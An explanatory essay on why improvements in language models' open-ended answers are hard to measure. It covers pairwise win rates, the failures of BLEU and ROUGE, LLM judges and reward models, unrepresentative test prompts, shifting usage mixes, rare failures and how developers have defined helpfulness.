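# Why it is hard to tell whether a language model's open-ended answers have improved

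## What is measured when one answer is called better than another

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt, which is everything the model receives before it answers, including earlier turns of the conversation. People ask these models for advice, explanations, plans, letters and stories. Most of these requests are open-ended, meaning that many different answers could satisfy them well. Developers often replace their models and generally present the new version as better. Whether it is better is an empirical question, but a difficult one to settle because nobody has a list of correct answers to check it against.

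Suppose a company has two versions of an assistant, A and B. Its staff collect 1,000 prompts, run both versions on each, and ask someone to pick the better answer in every pair, with no ties allowed. B wins 540 times, or 54%, and the company announces that the new version answers better. This procedure is common. Each judgment is called a pairwise comparison, and the share a model wins is its win rate.

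Suppose a tenant writes one of the 1,000 prompts: "My landlord wants to raise my rent by 15%. What should I do?" A good answer might be a short, polite letter proposing a smaller rise. Another might explain which notice periods and legal limits to look up, since these vary by location. A third might compare the extra rent with the cost of moving. The letter suits a tenant who has decided to stay and negotiate, but is of little use to one who suspects the increase is illegal. By contrast, "What is 17 times 24?" has one correct answer, 408, so any two people who mark the same 1,000 sums will get the same total.

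Zhou and Shbita (2026) explain in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* that tasks like the tenant's have no single correct output, nor even a finite set of them. One way around this is to test only what a program can check, as the widely used test IFEval does with instructions about length, keywords and format. Zhou and Shbita ran IFEval on a mock model that prints the same meaningless string of letters whatever the request. It scored 17.55, while GPT-2, an old but real language model, scores 19.72. Such a test can check the form of an answer while leaving its content almost untested.

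### The quantity an evaluator wants

What the company would like to know is how much more B's answers are worth to the people who receive them. For each request, and each person who might make it, one would take the value of B's answer, subtract the value of A's, and average the differences so that common requests count for more than rare ones. As a formula:

Δ = E [ v(B(x); x, u) − v(A(x); x, u) ]

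Here x is a prompt, u is the user and the situation behind the prompt, and A(x) and B(x) are the two versions' answers. The value function v gives the worth of an answer to that user in that situation. E is the average over prompts, users, and the randomness in the answers, since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If Δ is positive, B is an improvement over A.

Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, defines nearly the same quantity without a term for the user, as the difference between two models' expected scores on one shared prompt distribution (how often each kind of prompt occurs). The average over users appears in work on training models from human preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a reason for choosing it: when types of user value answers differently, only a weighted sum of their values gives a single model a well-defined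 goal, and the plain average is the natural candidate. Because an average can hide differences between contexts, *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) separates a model's value across its whole population of users from its value in a given context. B could have the higher average and still write worse letters to landlords.

The trouble is that the company knows neither the prompt distribution, nor the users, nor v.

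A test can sample 1,000 prompts from past use, and each then counts for one thousandth of the result. Evaluators commonly weight prompts equally, as *Scoring What Matters* (2026) does in its analyses, so whoever chooses the prompts also sets the weights. Past use may also be a poor guide to how people will use the new version. Li illustrates this with two models that draft emails for 100 users each. Both produce a usable draft of a routine email 90% of the time, but on difficult emails the new model succeeds 70% of the time and the old one 30%. The new model's routine drafts are also more often excellent, and an excellent draft encourages the user to try something harder next. In the second round, the new model therefore receives 80 difficult requests and 10 routine ones, while the old model receives the reverse. The new model's success rate for that round is 72.2%, against 83.3% for the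 old, although it is at least as good on every kind of email. A live trial could therefore favour the old model even though a test on a fixed list of prompts would favour the new one.

Users are even harder to observe, because a prompt seldom contains the facts that a good answer depends on. For example, the company sees a tenant's question without knowing the tenant's lease terms, savings or temperament.

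Evaluators can disagree about an answer's value, v, even when the correct answer is known. *UtilityBench* (2026), which covers 20 models, penalizes errors more on some questions than on others and includes questions that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered the answerable questions more accurately than the older GPT-5, but its overall utility was lower because it refused fewer of the questions it should have refused. The same answers would therefore lead an evaluator who equates value with accuracy to rank GPT-5.6 Sol above GPT-5, and one who also weighs the severity of mistakes to rank it below.

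Evaluators therefore use a proxy, a quantity they can measure in place of the one that matters. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that social scientists normally work this way, measuring democracy or ideology only through observable signs. They distinguish four levels: the loose idea, an explicit definition of it, the instrument, and the measurements it yields. In the company's case, the loose idea is "a better answer", the instrument is a person choosing between two texts, and the measurement is 54%. The company skipped the explicit definition, so it cannot check whether the choices reflect what it meant by "better". Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure.

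### Word overlap and its failure

For about two decades the usual proxy was resemblance to a text that a person had written. It came from machine translation, where judging output by hand was slow and expensive. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy), which compares a machine's translation with one or more reference answers, that is, answers written in advance. BLEU counts the share of the machine's single words that also occur in a reference, then the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four. With these shares written as p₁ to p₄, and the usual equal weights, the score is

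BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where BP is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Two years later Chin-Yew Lin did something similar for summaries in *ROUGE* (2004), short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. One of its variants, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps permitted.

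BLEU and ROUGE-L can score a dangerous answer above a correct one. Suppose the reference answer is the sound medical advice "Do not give honey to a baby under one year old." One model writes "Infants should have no honey before their first birthday." Another writes "You can give honey to a baby under one year old." The dangerous sentence shares nine of its eleven words with the reference, all in a row, so the matching fractions of its one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences are 9/11, 8/10, 7/9 and 6/8. Its BLEU score is 0.79 and its ROUGE-L score is 0.82. The correct sentence shares only the word "honey" with the reference. It has no matching two-word sequence, so its BLEU score is 0, and its ROUGE-L score is 0.10.

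Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, make the same point with a summary of the Apollo 11 mission in which the astronauts go to Mars. The summary keeps most of the reference's phrases, so it would outscore a correct paraphrase. They recommend comparing each answer with several well-written references. This helps in translation, where the source text limits what a good version can say, but much less with the tenant's question, because no list of references would include every good answer. Zhang, Zecevic and colleagues (2025) observe in *ARGENT* that story-writing and similar tasks usually have no references.

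Even in translation, the word-overlap measure BLEU was less reliable than its users assumed. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn showed that the phrases of an 18-word machine translation could be shuffled in at least 40,320 ways without lowering its score. They also looked at a 2005 evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency, in which the Arabic-to-English entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. English speakers had produced that entry by choosing among the machine's phrases and editing the result. Among the six fully automatic entries, which were built alike, BLEU correlated closely with human scores for preserved meaning (R² = 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit). Including the edited entry lowered R² to 0.14. BLEU could thus rank systems that wrote in similar ways, but it underrated the entry that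 was written differently.

Measures of word overlap also work poorly for conversation. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) give an example in which someone suggests going to the cinema. The recorded reply declines in favour of something active, while a model's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are reasonable, but the model's gets a BLEU score of 0. When the researchers compared automatic scores with human ratings on Twitter conversations, the best word-overlap measure reached a rank correlation of 0.36 and ROUGE only 0.12. On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, none of the measures correlated significantly with the ratings. The ratings were not just noise, since those from two groups of human judges correlated with each other at about 0.95. For questions that need long answers, such as "What causes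 traffic?", *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) reports that ROUGE-L scores differed very little between trivial answers and strong ones.

Perhaps the most telling result concerned summaries, the task for which Lin had designed ROUGE. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with systems trained specifically on reference summaries. GPT-3's summaries scored on average 7 ROUGE-L points lower, yet the people in the study clearly preferred them. Until then, researchers had distrusted small differences in ROUGE but assumed that gaps of 5 points or more reflected human preference. The specialised systems had learned the style of the references, which raised their ROUGE scores.

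Later measures compare numerical representations of meaning instead of words. One of these, BERTScore, follows human judgment more closely than ROUGE does, according to *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025). But it still needs a reference, and a good answer that takes a different approach from the reference is still at a disadvantage. BLEU is still used, but mostly with a caveat. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that with a single reference, BLEU is often close to zero even for high-quality open-ended text.

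### Scores, comparisons and those who make them

Without a reference, a person or a program has to judge the answer directly. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) divides the methods into absolute evaluation, which gives each answer a score, and ranking, of which the pairwise comparison is the simplest form. NIST's judges gave separate scores from 1 to 5 for fluency and for how much of the meaning survived. Such scores give some indication of how good an answer is, but they depend on each rater's own sense of what deserves a 4. In a comparison, a strict rater is equally strict with both answers. Raters can also compare answers to any prompt, and they can start without a definition of quality, which helps when there is no agreed definition. These seem to be the main reasons comparisons became the dominant method as models' answers grew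 longer and more varied.

A rater is a person who scores or compares answers. In a study of news summaries, Goyal and colleagues recruited 60 raters for each of two sets of 100 articles, one from CNN and one from the BBC. Three raters read the competing summaries of each article and picked the best and the worst. The researchers deliberately did not define a good summary and asked raters to go by what they would like to see when browsing the web. This avoids imposing the researchers' taste on the raters, but nobody can say exactly which quality decided their choices. Side-by-side reading also becomes impractical for long conversations. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes an alternative in which both models prepare an answer, but the user sees and rates only one, chosen at random.

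An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) instructed to do the rater's job. It is far cheaper than a human rater but has its own biases. Its verdict also depends on the set-up, so *Scoring What Matters* treats the judge model, its settings and its rubric (a written list of criteria) as parts of the scorer, and changing any of them produces a different scorer. Some evidence favours such judges over word overlap. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), three people marked 200 short factual answers as right or wrong. An LLM judge's agreement with them was 0.723, compared with 0.142 for ROUGE. The researchers had picked cases on which the two methods conflicted, so the gap is wider than it would be on ordinary answers. The judge was also given the correct answer, which no judge of the tenant's question would have.

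A reward model is a model trained on many human comparisons to give any answer a score. Developers use it chiefly in training, to steer a language model towards answers that people choose. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, set out the usual assumption behind it, known as the Bradley–Terry model. Every answer has a utility, and the chance that a rater prefers B's answer to A's is

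1 / (1 + e^(−β × (utility of B's answer − utility of A's answer)))

When the two answers have equal utility, the chance that a rater prefers B's is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as B's utility advantage grows. The number β expresses how reliably raters notice a difference. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. It normally produces one set of scores for everybody, which Gölz and colleagues describe as the utilities of a "mythical" user.

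All these methods can produce a win rate, but its value depends on how ties are treated. If the company had allowed ties and recorded 400 wins for B, 280 ties and 320 losses, it could have reported 54% by counting each tie as half a win, 55.6% by dropping the ties, or 40% by counting only outright wins. A win rate also doesn't measure how good either assistant is, since 54% is compatible with both being excellent or both being poor.

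A more serious loss is that a comparison doesn't record how strongly a rater preferred an answer. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, this can reverse the conclusion. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, β is 10, and the change to version B gives 60% of users a gain of 0.2 and the other 40% a loss of 0.4. Users who gain choose B's answer 88% of the time, and users who lose choose it about 2% of the time, so B's win rate is 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.02, or 54%. But the average change in utility, which is the Δ that the company wanted, is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.4 = −0.04, a net loss for users.

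Collecting more comparisons would narrow the margin of error around the 54% but would not solve this problem. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies a single comparison, any method of choosing among answers will in some cases fall short of the best achievable average utility by a factor of about β/2, however many users take part. If β is 10, the method achieves about a fifth of the best average utility in those cases.

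## Choosing test prompts when the possible inputs have no end

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The tenant's question about a 15% rent increase is a little under 20 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible strings of 20 tokens. Each further turn of a conversation multiplies the number, so there are 10^200 possible pairs of messages of that length, not counting the model's possible answers in between. The company's 1,000 prompts are a tiny fraction of what users could send.

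The number of possible inputs would not be a problem by itself, because the precision of a random sample depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. Pollsters can learn a lot about a large country from 1,000 people. But giving every string of tokens the same chance of selection, as a pollster can do with citizens, would be useless. Almost all the strings are gibberish made of word fragments, scraps of code and characters from different scripts, and nobody would care which assistant handled those better. Even if 10^50 of the strings were sensible requests, a uniform draw would find one with a probability of 1 in 10^50.

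Evaluators therefore have to make some prompts more likely than others, which means assuming a prompt distribution, even if they never mention one. For example, a test with 500 coding prompts and 500 writing prompts gives equal weight to those two uses and no weight to any other.

### Where the prompts come from

The obvious source of test prompts is a record of what people have already asked. Companies have these records for their own products but rarely publish them because the conversations are private. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), for example, analyses conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot that the researchers cannot release, and repeats the analysis on a public collection called WildChat. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI built WildChat by putting two chatbots on Hugging Face, a website for sharing machine-learning models and datasets. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's models and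 were free to anyone who agreed to share their conversations. The original collection has a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and a larger version followed.

Another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, also has about a million conversations. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), they involve 25 models and up to 210,000 internet addresses, and come from a demonstration of the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. The collection records less about the circumstances of each conversation than WildChat.

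The people in these logs are unlikely to be typical users. *WildChat* (2024) acknowledges that most visitors to Hugging Face probably work with computers, which may inflate the number of coding questions. Links on Reddit brought in members of particular forums, and anonymity may have attracted people with requests they would not make from a registered account. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that a free service without a login may have drawn people with lower incomes or from countries where ChatGPT is banned. It also cites evidence that heavy users account for a larger share of WildChat than of a random sample of Copilot logs.

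Even counting the users is difficult. WildChat identifies them only by a scrambled form of their internet address, and the larger version contains huge late spikes in traffic. When cleaning that version, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* removed 3,099 addresses and 677,000 conversations, more than 200 per address. An evaluator who drew prompts at random from the raw log would be sampling conversations rather than people, so a few very active sources could strongly influence the result.

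Logs also contain no prompts from people who don't use chatbots, and users may have stopped asking for things that earlier models did badly. If version B can do something that no earlier version could, the logs may contain few prompts that test it.

Experts can write prompts to fill some of these gaps. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI systems' answers about the news. The test uses real questions with minimal editing, expert-written prompts for situations that real questions seldom cover, and synthetic (model-generated) prompts for what is still missing. Synthetic prompts are also useful in pairs that differ in a single respect, such as two questions about the same policy with opposite political slants.

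Neither addition represents ordinary use. Goldfarb and colleagues warn that a test made entirely of polished expert questions would miss failures that occur when a request is messy or its purpose is unclear. A housing lawyer might ask "Under what conditions may a landlord raise the rent by 15% during a fixed-term lease?", while a tenant might type "rent going up 15% help". Synthetic prompts probably have a similar weakness, because a model generating user requests will tend to produce those it treats as typical. Real prompts have the right wording, but they too usually lack facts about the user that a good answer depends on.

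### How the mix of uses changes

A sample that matched real use perfectly would still go out of date. A 2025 working paper by researchers at OpenAI and Harvard examined about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* reports that writing fell from 36% to 24% of use within about a year, while requests for information rose from 14% to 24%. Programming made up only 4.2% of messages, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

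The mix at Anthropic is very different. Coding was the largest use of its Claude models in February 2026, at 35%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. The ten most common tasks on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, had fallen from 24% to 19% of traffic in three months. Such changes happen partly because users move between products. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes coding as migrating from the chat service to the API, through which other software sends requests to the model. A developer who sampled only chats would see coding decline even if people were asking for more of it overall. OpenAI's published figures similarly leave out business accounts and the coding agent Codex, so they probably understate business and technical uses, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) notes.

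New features and new users also change the mix of requests. After OpenAI released an image generator in April 2026, requests involving images and other media rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages worldwide, and to more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English. The mix varies by country too. In an earlier edition of its index, Anthropic found that coding accounted for over half of Claude use in India and about a third worldwide.

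Individual users change too. Six months after signing up, ChatGPT users send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task, according to the same OpenAI data on adoption. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which follows the same participants over time, finds that their topics grew steadily more varied and included more questions about physical and mental health. A company with the same customers as last year could therefore receive requests where mistakes are more serious.

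Some variation happens much faster, within days or even hours. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) shows that personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Recipe requests are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic's earlier reports each used a seven-day sample, but the company now samples continuously. A test set drawn from a single week may represent only that week.

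All these shares depend on a program that sorts conversations by topic, and it can sort them wrongly. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), for instance, reuses classification instructions validated in an earlier study, without a manual check on the Australian conversations. Differences of a few percentage points between studies may come from how the conversations were labeled. Anthropic and OpenAI also define their categories differently, though this probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 35% and 4.2% for coding.

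### What the mix does to the 54%

Suppose half of the company's 1,000 prompts were about coding and half about writing. B won 300 of the 500 coding comparisons, or 60%, and 240 of the 500 writing comparisons, or 48%. Together these make the 540 wins that the company announced. If s is the share of writing in real use, B's win rate is

0.60 × (1 − s) + 0.48 × s = 0.60 − 0.12 × s

B's lead disappears when writing makes up five sixths of use, about 83%. Above that share, A wins more often, even though the models and the judges' preferences haven't changed.

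Such a share is realistic. In the 2025 study of ChatGPT, writing made up 24% of messages and programming 4.2%. Writing is therefore 85% of the two combined, which would give B a win rate of 49.8%. On a service where coding was 35% of use, and B did as well on everything else as it did on writing, the win rate would be 52.2%. But the company tested only coding and writing, so it has no evidence for that assumption. Its most informative result is the two separate win rates, 60% on coding and 48% on writing, because a customer who only writes letters could see from them that B is slightly worse for that use.

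### How far test prompts can be from real ones

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied what happens when a model receives prompts from a different time or group of people. Their method, LENS, uses the first message and answer from 479,000 English conversations in WildChat. They divided the data separately into 12 consecutive periods, eight groups of users by when they first appeared and how much they wrote, and nine regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

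They then fine-tuned (further trained) three small open models on conversations from one part of the data. Each resulting model answered prompts from another part, and GPT-4o judged its answers against those of a copy trained on conversations from that other part. For example, a model trained on conversations from Tokyo and one trained on conversations from California both answered Californian prompts. The researchers tested 192 such settings, with 100 prompts each. They also measured how similar the two sets of prompts were with MAUVE, a score that is close to 1 for similar sets of texts and close to 0 for very different ones. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

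| Difference between training and test prompts | Similarity (MAUVE) | Lost to the matched model | Won against the matched model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Group of users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The average loss rate of 73%, which Seegmiller and Preum describe as a performance drop, is the share of comparisons lost and doesn't show how much worse the answers were. The 72 regional settings include every pair of regions in both directions, so the Tokyo and California models competed once on prompts from Tokyo and once on prompts from California. Loss rates in these settings were close to 88%, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so the winner must have changed in nearly every pair when the test prompts changed.

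Differences between prompts may not have caused all of these losses. Prompts from different groups of users were more alike than prompts from different periods, yet models lost twice as often in the comparisons between groups. One likely reason is that the time comparisons gave both models conversations from the early periods, whereas models for different groups had no training conversations in common. Seegmiller and Preum also noticed that heavy users often sent slight variations of one template, so the matched model may have trained on prompts almost identical to those in the test. A win rate of 1% between copies of the same model, trained on equal amounts of data, is so lopsided that some such explanation seems necessary. The models were also small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and each had trained on only 5,000 to 10,000 conversations. A leading assistant in 2026 has had far broader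 training and would probably lose less.

A comparison of coding tasks gives more direct evidence that a well-known test can differ from how people now use models. SWE-bench is a family of tests in which a coding agent, a model that can edit files and run commands, must resolve a real issue from an open-source project. For *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) collected about 20,000 sessions that people had with coding agents in June and July 2026, 14,603 of them about code. They had a language model label each session by type of task, technical field, purpose and the user's role, and did the same for 1,531 tasks from three versions of SWE-bench.

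Bug fixing made up 67.4% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 13.8% of the labelled coding sessions. Every SWE-bench task counted as programming, compared with 53.1% of the sessions. Software developers accounted for 81.5% of the SWE-bench tasks and 68% of the sessions. If version B beat version A 60% of the time at fixing bugs and half the time at everything else, its win rate would be 56.7% with SWE-bench's mix of tasks and 51.4% with the mix in the real sessions.

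Shi and colleagues summarise such differences with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. It gives the proportion of one set that would have to change category to match the other. For broad types of task, they report a distance of 0.72 between SWE-bench and real coding sessions. This somewhat overstates the mismatch, because the model assigned no type of task to nearly half of the coding sessions, and they evidently counted these as a separate category. Among labelled sessions alone, the distance would be 0.47, which is still large, though the sessions come from users of one service over two months.

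### Failures too rare to appear in the test

A random sample can represent ordinary use well and still contain no example of a rare but serious failure. Suppose the company checks B's 1,000 answers for dangerous advice, such as telling a tenant simply to stop paying rent, and finds none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent random prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

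(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 prompts, it gives an upper limit of 0.3%. In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT's users sent roughly 2.5 billion messages a day, so a 0.3% failure rate would mean about 7.5 million failures a day. To bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000, OpenAI would need to test 300,000 random prompts without a failure. It would also need someone able to recognise a failure in each answer.

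The limit is weaker for particular groups of prompts. If only 50 of the 1,000 prompts are about housing and the model fails on none of them, its failure rate on such questions could still be as high as about 6%. The rule also applies only to prompts drawn at random from the use that matters, so a thousand coding prompts without a failure would put no limit on the failure rate for advice to tenants.

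A new failure on 0.3% of prompts would also be far too rare to notice in the win rate, which it could lower by at most 0.3 percentage points, from 54% to 53.7%. Experts can write prompts that expose such failures sooner because they know where to look. But if B fails on 5 of 100 prompts that an expert designed to be difficult, we still don't know how often it would fail in ordinary use.

### Small changes around one prompt

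The same request can come in many forms, and a model's answer may depend on details that hardly seem to matter. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested two small models. One of them, Qwen 2.5, passed 26 of 30 tests that involved answering questions from supplied documents with citations. It passed only 9 after Commey added general-purpose rules to the user's prompt. Thirty cases are too few to estimate a typical effect, but a drop of 17 is hard to attribute to chance. Stricter instructions about output format, however, made both models better at extracting data.

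Commey recommends checking whether a model answers paraphrases of a question consistently. This check needs no reference answer, so it is attractive for open-ended requests. However, two different replies to the tenant may both be good, so the evaluator has to judge whether they are equally useful rather than whether they agree.

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, examined even smaller changes. They took 40 requests for explanations, advice, comparisons and technical detail, and added a ban on something trivial. Some versions banned commas, colons or semicolons, and others banned bullet points, the word "the", or connecting words such as "however". GPT-4o then judged how thoroughly each constrained answer covered the topic compared with an unconstrained one. Scores fell for all seven models, by between 17% and 48%, and GPT-4o preferred the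 unconstrained answer in at least 78% of the pairs for every model.

The constrained answers were much shorter, so the judge might just have favoured longer answers. The researchers checked this in two ways. Ten people with scientific or technical training compared 960 pairs from three of the models, without knowing which answer was which. They scored the constrained answers 17% to 47% lower for comprehensiveness, and scores for information fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as scores for surface qualities such as readability. In a separate analysis of 192 pairs, only about half of the factual claims in the unconstrained answers also appeared in the constrained ones.

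The models could have done better. When three of them answered some of the questions freely and then rewrote their answers to satisfy the ban, they kept 59% to 96% of the original length, compared with 13% to 52% when the ban applied from the start. The same models showed no consistent decline before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that this training ties a model's helpfulness to a few familiar styles of answer.

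Few people ban commas, but businesses often ask for a corporate tone, legal caution or no friendly opening, and these instructions caused similar losses of 22% to 34%. None of the seven models was among the leading ones of late 2026, so current assistants may be less affected. Comprehensiveness is also an imperfect measure of value, because a user who forbids bullet points may be happy with a shorter answer. Even so, the experiment is a reason to test prompts with style instructions as well as clean ones. If a fifth of real users added a style instruction, and B won only 30% of comparisons on those prompts, its win rate would fall from 54% on clean prompts to 49.2% overall.

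Conversation history varies far more than punctuation does. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report, the median chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of exchange, while the median session that produces one in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, has a single human prompt. Many tests, including LENS, reduce this variation by using only opening messages. This excludes most of what happens when someone writes an article by chatting, including the user's corrections of misunderstandings and requests for a different tone.

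Later turns of a conversation are hard to test because they depend on earlier answers. If a logged user wrote "make it shorter" about a long letter from an old model, the message makes little sense after a short letter from B. The evaluator can keep the old model's letter in the prompt, but then B has to continue a conversation it might never have produced. A second model can play the user instead, though the results then depend on how well it imitates people's reactions. Real users would avoid both problems, but each version would get different follow-up messages, so the evaluator could no longer compare answers to identical prompts.

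Later turns can change the ranking of models. Shi and colleagues gave nine models the same 129 tasks in Claude Code, scored the results out of 100 against a rubric, and then sent each model detailed feedback on its work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked eighth on its first attempt, with 76.9, and third after the feedback, with 96.1. LongCat-2.0 started almost 6 points ahead of it and finished about 4 points behind. The feedback came from other models and followed the same rubric as the scores, so it was more precise than most users' comments and closer to what the test rewarded. Even so, a model's first answer poorly predicted how well it would respond to criticism.

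With 1,000 judgments, the company could test 1,000 requests once each or 250 requests in four versions each. Using four versions would show how much the wording matters, but the test would cover fewer needs, and four answers to nearly the same question provide less information about the overall win rate than answers to four unrelated questions.

### Better samples and what they cost

Evaluators can make a test resemble real use through stratified sampling, which means sorting prompts into categories and drawing a set number from each. Shi and colleagues selected 300 tasks from their 14,603 coding sessions this way. They gave each category a quota in proportion to its share of the sessions, then repeatedly added the session that did most to fill the remaining quotas across all their labels. Bug fixing, for example, accounted for 1,046 sessions, so its quota was 21.5, and the selection contains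 22 bug-fixing tasks. On every set of labels, the total variation distance between the 300 tasks and the full set of sessions was below 0.025.

This match depends on how accurate the labels are, and later steps can undo it. To turn the 300 candidates into a usable test, Shi and colleagues excluded trivial edits, simple searches for information, and tasks that required private files or online accounts. This is sensible because easy tasks don't separate good models from bad ones, and nobody can run a task with missing files. But people do ask for trivial edits, and much professional work involves private files. The researchers continued to balance the categories as they reduced the set to 129 tasks, but the distances they report are for the 300 candidates before screening.

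Proportional quotas also leave few examples of rare requests. A kind of prompt that makes up 1% of use gets 10 places among 1,000, too few to learn much about it. An evaluator can include 100 instead and then reweight the results by multiplying each category's win rate by its share of real use and adding up the products. The company can use the same method to update its 54% whenever the mix of requests changes, without collecting new judgments.

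Reweighting makes the result less precise. If the company wants its 500 coding and 500 writing prompts to represent a service with 15% coding and 85% writing, each coding comparison counts as 0.3 comparisons and each writing comparison as 1.7. The result is then about as precise as one from 670 prompts drawn in the right proportions. If a category makes up a tiny part of the test but a large part of use, a handful of judgments can decide the outcome. Reweighting can't help with a category that the test omits, such as requests for images in a test that predates the image generator. It also doesn't correct for differences within a category. If the test's writing prompts asked for short stories but real users ask for letters to landlords, the 48% may be wrong whatever its weight.

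Some evaluators prefer to remove similar prompts so that no kind of question dominates. *Consistent and Distinctive* (Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reasoning test with many near-identical chemistry questions inflates the scores of models that are good at chemistry. That criticism is fair if the test is meant to measure general ability. But removing similar prompts can be a mistake when estimating value to users, because a question that thousands of people ask in similar words should count for more than one that a single person asks. The paper's method is also hard to assess, because the paper says it selects dissimilar prompts but defines it formally in a way that would select similar ones.

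Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep about 65% of their prompts fixed so that results can be compared over time, and to replace the rest as the subject develops and use changes. They fix this core before each round of testing and keep the prompts secret so that developers cannot tune their models to them. But this secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the prompts are reasonable or resemble what people ask. The fixed prompts also become outdated, and results on the replaced prompts can't be compared between rounds unless the evaluator also runs the old model on the new prompts.

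The two parts are worth reporting separately. Suppose the company's test had 650 fixed prompts and 350 new ones, and B won 377 comparisons on the fixed prompts and 163 on the new ones. B would again have 540 wins in total, or 54%, but it would have won 58% of the comparisons on prompts its developers had used for earlier versions and only 47% on prompts they had never seen.

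## What counts as useful when the request leaves it open

Even if the prompts were perfectly representative, the company's raters would have to decide what makes one answer better than another. A rater comparing a letter to the landlord with an explanation of notice periods has to judge which would be more useful to the tenant, but the prompt contains almost no information about the tenant.

The company could supply the definition it skipped by describing "usefulness" as how much an answer helps people do what they were trying to do, allowing for the time it takes to read. It could then check whether raters' choices are a good sign of usefulness, for instance by asking some tenants which answer they would act on and comparing their replies with the raters' choices.

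### How developers have defined helpfulness

Developers usually call this quality helpfulness. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. It said a helpful assistant should make a clear and concise attempt at the task, ask for any details it needs, and redirect ill-informed requests. For example, the assistant might suggest another approach to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language, which is far too low-level for the job. An appendix defines helpfulness more broadly, as always trying to do what is in people's best interests, but leaves open whether that means what people want, what they would want on reflection, or their wellbeing. The people who compared the models' answers generally received a much shorter instruction, to pick the most helpful and honest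 answer.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) mostly let raters interpret "helpful" as they saw fit. Its purpose was to test training techniques, which didn't require a definition. But a model trained on raters' choices learns whatever mixture of meanings they had in mind.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers defined helpfulness more specifically, as following instructions and inferring the user's intention. They hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 73% of the time. But they hadn't written the users' prompts, and the researchers acknowledged that a contractor might read a prompt differently from how the user meant it. Agreement doesn't rule this out, because two contractors can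 make the same wrong guess. The researchers also told contractors to skip very unclear requests, which removed some of the cases where guessing is hardest. They put helpfulness to the user first in training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so an answer preferred under the training instructions could lose under the evaluation instructions.

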